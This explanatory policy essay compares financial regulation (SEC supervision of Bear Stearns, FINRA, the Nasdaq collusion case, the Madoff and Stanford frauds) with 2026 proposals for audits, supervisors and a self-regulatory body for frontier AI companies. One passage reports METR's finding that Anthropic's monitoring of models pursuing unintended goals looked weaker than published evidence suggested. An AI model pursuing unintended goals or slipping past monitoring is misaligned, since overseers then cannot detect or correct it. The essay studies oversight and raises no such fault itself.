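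Kwak does not know how much leverage the rule added and thinks it may not have been much, but he notes that leverage rose at all of the banks after 2004. He also considers 1998 a poor benchmark because the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management got into trouble that year.

The better complaint is that the SEC gave the banks a capital discount in exchange for supervision and then supplied very little supervision.

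### Outside review of AI companies in 2026

Outside reviewers also examine AI companies by agreement. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), at the start of 2026 each company negotiated its own contracts with reviewers, the public rarely saw the terms, and the company had substantial influence over what reviewers examined and published. The paper ranks reviews on four levels, according to how much the reviewer has to take on trust. The best existing reviews reach the first level. Only the fourth would rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody can yet carry out a review at the third or fourth.

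The permanent, employee-level access that Amodei offered outside evaluators in September 2026, and that Altman then promised at OpenAI too, would let reviewers see much more, but it would not let them block a release. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that at most AI companies an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". They want an outside supervisor with the power to stop a release, first by contract and later by law, and point out that bank supervision also began by agreement before statutes made it binding.

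METR's October review of one section of Anthropic's risk report shows what a reviewer can do without that power. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It had seen unpublished examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It could not delay a model, but it could tell the public about its doubts, whereas the SEC's monitors had left their doubts about Bear Stearns in internal memos.

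The US government went further than any evaluator when it made Anthropic take down two models in June, but it relied on a tip from Amazon.

### Permanent supervisors

Some writers want each AI company to have its own permanent team of official supervisors, as the largest banks do, with rights to information and the power to act on it. Peter Wills, who has argued for this, would let supervisors prohibit, delay, modify or reverse the release of a model. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest US banking groups, at least five times as many as the SEC had monitoring Bear Stearns.

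Such a team reads a bank's internal reports, some of them daily, and talks regularly to people at every level, including the board. It occasionally investigates one subject in depth. At an AI company, it would start by examining how the company manages risk, and might repeat a safety test whose result looked surprising. The team would not have to work in the company's offices. British bank supervisors mostly work off site, while one of the main US agencies keeps staff permanently at banks.

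The strongest reason for continuous oversight of AI is that companies use their most advanced models internally before they sell them, especially for AI research. An official who reviewed only releases would miss a model that caused damage inside the company or that someone stole before launch. The cost should be manageable, because only a handful of US companies develop frontier models and they could pay for the oversight through fees, as banks often do.

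*Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, an OECD working paper by Philipp Paech, who teaches financial law at the London School of Economics, examines what digital regulation can learn from finance. Before 2008, firms knew far more than their regulators. Lenders outside the ordinary banking system, with some $60 trillion between them, did much the same work as banks, almost entirely out of officials' sight. Paech concludes that governments must impose reporting duties before a crisis, because nobody can act on risks they don't know about.

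Bear Stearns is an awkward case for this argument, since the SEC could see the firm accumulating mortgages. Paech partly answers this by also calling for regulators to have the authority to act on a forecast of harm and to prepare emergency plans in advance. He contrasts the improvised handling of Bear and Lehman with the more orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank, where officials had procedures ready. He also warns that governments disagree about the purpose of digital regulation, whereas financial supervisors could at least agree that they wanted stability.

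Permanent teams also risk regulatory capture. Officials who deal with the same company every day may come to see things its way, or hope to work there for far more money. Because supervisors have a lot of discretion, they can be lenient without breaking any rules. The SEC's inspection office had kept an ethics manual for its inspectors since 1997, but the staff who worked closely with the five investment banks had none, and the inspector general recommended one. A manual would help with gifts and job offers, but it would do less about officials who sincerely come to share the company's outlook.

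The record of bank supervisors is a more serious objection, because they had legal powers and still failed. The economist Darrell Duffie quotes Richard Spillenkothen, who directed banking supervision at the Federal Reserve from 1991 to 2006. Spillenkothen wrote that career supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the SEC and another bank regulator had failed to identify and prevent the build-up of extreme leverage and risk. The GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2009) found that bank supervisors had hesitated much as the SEC had. Examiners noticed weak risk management at large institutions before the crisis but did not act forcefully, partly because the institutions still looked financially strong.

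Credit Suisse also collapsed after its supervisor had found many problems. The Swiss regulator FINMA says it carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 matters that needed action. In March 2023 depositors rushed to withdraw their money and the bank had to sell itself to its rival UBS, although it still met its capital requirements. FINMA had no power to impose fines and has since asked for that power.

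These failures suggest that officials find it hard to act against a firm that looks healthy and meets the formal requirements. An AI supervisor would often face this problem, since a company's most successful model may also be its most dangerous. The failures don't prove that supervision is useless, because the public rarely hears about banks that supervisors quietly steer out of trouble.

The inspector general's first recommendation addressed this hesitation by having the SEC identify in advance the events, such as a credit downgrade or a sharp rise in borrowing costs, after which a firm should have to raise capital even if it looked sound on paper. An AI regulator could similarly require a company to delay releasing a model if an outside team cannot reproduce its main safety results. Officials would then need a reason to allow the release, and the delay would not depend on their willingness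 to intervene.

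## FINRA and the proposals for a similar body for AI

Every US firm that trades securities for the public must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), whereas the five investment banks could leave the SEC's programme at any time. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government agency's oversight. In 2026 several people, including the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an SRO for frontier AI.

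### How FINRA works

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). Its board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with any member.

FINRA writes the rules, but the SEC has final authority over them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and for the next 60 days the public can comment and the SEC can reverse it. A major change needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them without a proposal from FINRA.

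If a broker persuades a retired client to keep switching investments to earn a commission on each switch, FINRA can demand the firm's records, fine the firm, order it to repay the client and ban the broker from the industry for life. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The ban works because every firm that could hire the broker has to be a member. If membership were optional, the broker could move to a firm that had never joined.

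AI companies already have a trade group, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates some of their work on risk. In April 2026 every major US frontier company except xAI belonged to it. But it has no legal powers, and a company can easily stay out, as xAI did.

| | A company's safety framework | Frontier Model Forum | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The company | Its members, by agreement | FINRA, with SEC approval |
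| How a firm escapes them | It rewrites the framework | It leaves, or never joins | It gives up the business |
| Who can punish a breach | A government, where a law requires the company to follow its framework | Nobody | FINRA and the SEC |

### FINRA's record

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated its dealers, who quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks almost never used the odd eighths (one, three, five and seven). This kept the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 to the gap instead of $125.

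Once newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest stocks suddenly started using odd eighths. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the association had not properly followed up signs of collusion. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims. The association separated its regulatory arm from the market, and the SEC made it give the public more seats on its board.

The Nasdaq case is an uncomfortable precedent for AI, because an AI body would also bring competitors together to agree on how they do business. Two outsiders caught the Nasdaq dealers by studying public price quotes. There is no public record of what AI companies' safety tests find, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if the companies agreed to keep a test easy.

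FINRA's worst failures came to light just after the financial crisis. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, had for years paid older clients with newer clients' money. When the fraud collapsed in December 2008, clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. Two months later, the SEC accused Allen Stanford of a similar fraud, in which his brokers had sold about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from his own bank in Antigua.

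FINRA appointed a committee to examine its conduct in both cases. The committee reported in 2009 that at least five sources had given FINRA credible warnings about Stanford's certificates between 2003 and 2005. Staff had hesitated, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities and so within their authority. Madoff's fraud was in his money-management business, which FINRA had no power to regulate, but the committee thought examiners had seen facts they should have pursued. The SEC had that power but also missed the fraud, despite repeated complaints. FINRA then opened an office for whistleblowers and a unit for detecting fraud. The committee also wanted FINRA to have authority over investment advisers, but Congress has not granted it.

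In both cases the fraud was at the edge of FINRA's jurisdiction. The equivalent for an AI body that tested models only before release would be a model that a company keeps for internal use.

More recent complaints are that FINRA is too lenient. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, who thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but applied the label to none in the first year. A consulting firm that works on securities lawsuits searched public records and found at least 13 brokerages that seemed to deserve it.

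FINRA's record has little to do with the 2008 crisis, because FINRA mainly polices how brokers treat their customers. The SEC was largely responsible for overseeing how much Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers borrowed and how many mortgages they held. The crisis and FINRA's survival are therefore equally weak evidence about how well FINRA works. An AI body would have to judge whether a new product could cause a disaster, which is closer to what the SEC was supposed to do at Bear Stearns than to what FINRA does with brokers.

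### The proposals of 2026

In April 2026, Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, argued for an AI body similar to FINRA. Under the proposal, Congress would require every frontier company to join the Frontier Model Forum, and a new federal agency would recognise the Forum as the industry's regulator. Thomas argued that binding rules for every company would end the race to the bottom on safety.

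Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set threshold on a test for dangerous biological knowledge. The company would have to run further tests and submit the results. If those were inadequate, it would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. A company that released the model anyway could face a suspension and fines with the force of federal law, and the government agency could go to court if the industry body did nothing.

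In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal regulation. Google's plan proposed a new body, a "FARO", modeled on FINRA's structure. That month, AI executives proposed to the G7 governments that companies and states share the work of setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society took part and the standards were enforceable.

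Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own proposal on 14 July. The industry would fund a standards body with independent technical experts on its board, and the body would test models jointly with government agencies and national laboratories. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, the government could make them compulsory for any model that a company wanted to distribute in the United States. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Elon Musk and Sam Altman praised the plan, and David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary testing but wanted a precise plan for making it compulsory, along with independent audits.

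Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would answer to the SEC. According to the article, which Claims Journal also ran as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the proposal was meant to please both Wall Street firms worried about AI-enabled hacking and AI companies tired of the government's improvised restrictions on their models. It was still undecided who would pay for the body and what exactly it would test.

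The plan got as far as a draft executive order. In late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated the draft for several weeks and then made little progress. On 29 September President Trump instead signed the voluntary accord with AI companies. "They're going to be policing each other," he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

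Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". But FINRA gets its force from mandatory membership, common rules and the power to punish violations, and the accord has none of these. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. By early December neither Congress nor the president had created an equivalent of FINRA for AI.

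The industry isn't united behind the idea either. An interviewer on a Lawfare podcast contrasted it with Amodei's preference for something like the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency that certifies aircraft, and with a proposal from Altman that is closer to how nuclear power is regulated.

### Who would control the board

Graham Steele, a former assistant Treasury secretary, would give such a body only a narrow role. In a September essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive research organization, Steele (2026) worries about rules that entrench a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. His colleague Elizabeth Wilkins wants workers and civil society to have a say, and argues in *Fear Itself* (2026) that AI companies' alarm about the technology is no reason to let them regulate themselves.

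Thomas takes the danger of regulatory capture seriously, and in July he published a more detailed design, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). In April he had wanted to give every member company a seat on the board. Under the July design, the members would elect a smaller number of industry governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. A government supervisor could order the body to write a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and could write the rule itself if the body's version was inadequate. Thomas thinks this threat alone should keep companies working, because they would rather draft a rule than have officials do it for them.

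The rule for choosing independent governors could undo the rest of this design. A candidate would need majority support from both the independent governors and the industry governors, because Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects. But if the board had ten industry governors, as FINRA's does, five of them could block any candidate by withholding their votes, so companies could keep their critics off the board.

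The small number of companies makes this worse. No single firm dominates FINRA's 3,000 members, but an AI body might have about a dozen, and three or four of those would matter far more than the rest. Thomas replies that a dozen companies are easier to watch than thousands, and that a fraud like Madoff's would be harder to hide among them. That is true of secret fraud, but officials knew Bear Stearns well, and the problem there was getting them to act.

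AI companies could also influence the body by funding it. Thomas proposes a levy on sellers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers, so that the body would not depend on a few AI companies for its income. The levy would reduce AI companies' influence less than it seems to, since Google and Microsoft sell computing power and also build frontier models.

Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to monitor the body. Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may require secret information, and Thomas expects examiners to need security clearances. The public could then not check some of the most important results.

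### Why not an ordinary agency?

Supporters answer that the government can't do the job alone because it hires slowly and pays too little. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which Congress will not pay a civil servant. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, also believes existing government systems are poorly suited to finding dangerous capabilities or judging companies' safeguards, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

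Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency the same advantages, but says it never has. Congress came closer than he acknowledges with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, funds itself with the fees they pay and sets its own pay scales, though nobody there earns $1 million. His stronger argument is that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not dismiss the board of a private body. An AI company that had quarrelled with the White House might reasonably prefer to be overseen by such a board.

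That independence may not last. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organization, describes how Congress left much of securities regulation to private bodies in the 1930s. Congress later found gaps in their performance, and in 1975 it gave the SEC far more power over them. The private bodies survived, but federal officials increasingly decided what they did.

Courts are also requiring closer government supervision of private regulators. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a government agency supervises how the body uses it. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a private regulator for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could reject the regulator's rules but not rewrite them. Congress promptly gave the commission the power to rewrite them. In 2024 another appeals court stopped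 FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

Expulsion from a compulsory AI body would likewise shut down a company's frontier business, so a court would probably want a government agency to review it first. Thomas's July design mostly avoids this problem by having the industry body examine companies and impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the government supervisor handles major violations that might require a suspension or a large fine. But the body could then not be relied on to stop a dangerous release by itself. The supervisor would need its own experts who could understand the danger quickly, and the difficulty of hiring such experts was the main reason for having a private body.

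### Would AI companies survive or fail together?

*Wall Street as Community of Fate* (2011), by the law professor Saule Omarova, proposes that self-regulation can work only if firms know they will survive or fail together and a strong regulator stands behind them. The best-known example is nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. Another bad accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, so each utility had a reason to care how the others ran theirs.

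The utilities also feared the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then sent the owner's directors a damning report on the company's management, and the top executives soon left. The report carried more weight because the government had already closed the plant. Omarova thought Wall Street lacked this sense of shared fate, partly because large banks could expect the government to rescue them.

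One AI company's safety problem can quickly become another's. After the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, it put similar pressure on OpenAI, and a catastrophe would presumably bring harsh rules for everyone. But AI companies compete for the same customers, whereas utilities mostly served separate regions and could tell each other about their mistakes without losing business. A business that leaves OpenAI over a scandal may well go to Anthropic. The companies also have unequal amounts to lose, since Google would survive a ban on frontier models and Anthropic might not. Chinese companies' models would compete with those of an American body's members, but the Chinese companies would have no vote in that body and little reason to protect its reputation.

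Omarova's other condition is further from being met. The SEC knows how to oversee a private regulator but lacks the expertise to judge an AI model. The government's main centre for testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has that expertise but no power to regulate. Its director resigned in July after about three months in the job. Congress could fix this by giving the centre legal powers and a reliable budget.

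It is harder to create a shared fate by law. One proposal that Thomas discusses would protect companies from some lawsuits if they joined a government-certified private regulator. If one member's safety failure led the government to withdraw the certificate, every member would lose the protection, so each would have a reason to watch the others. But if a single body covered the whole industry, the government would have to remove every leading AI company's protection at once. Companies might doubt that the government would do this while it was racing China, much as large banks doubted that it would let them fail.
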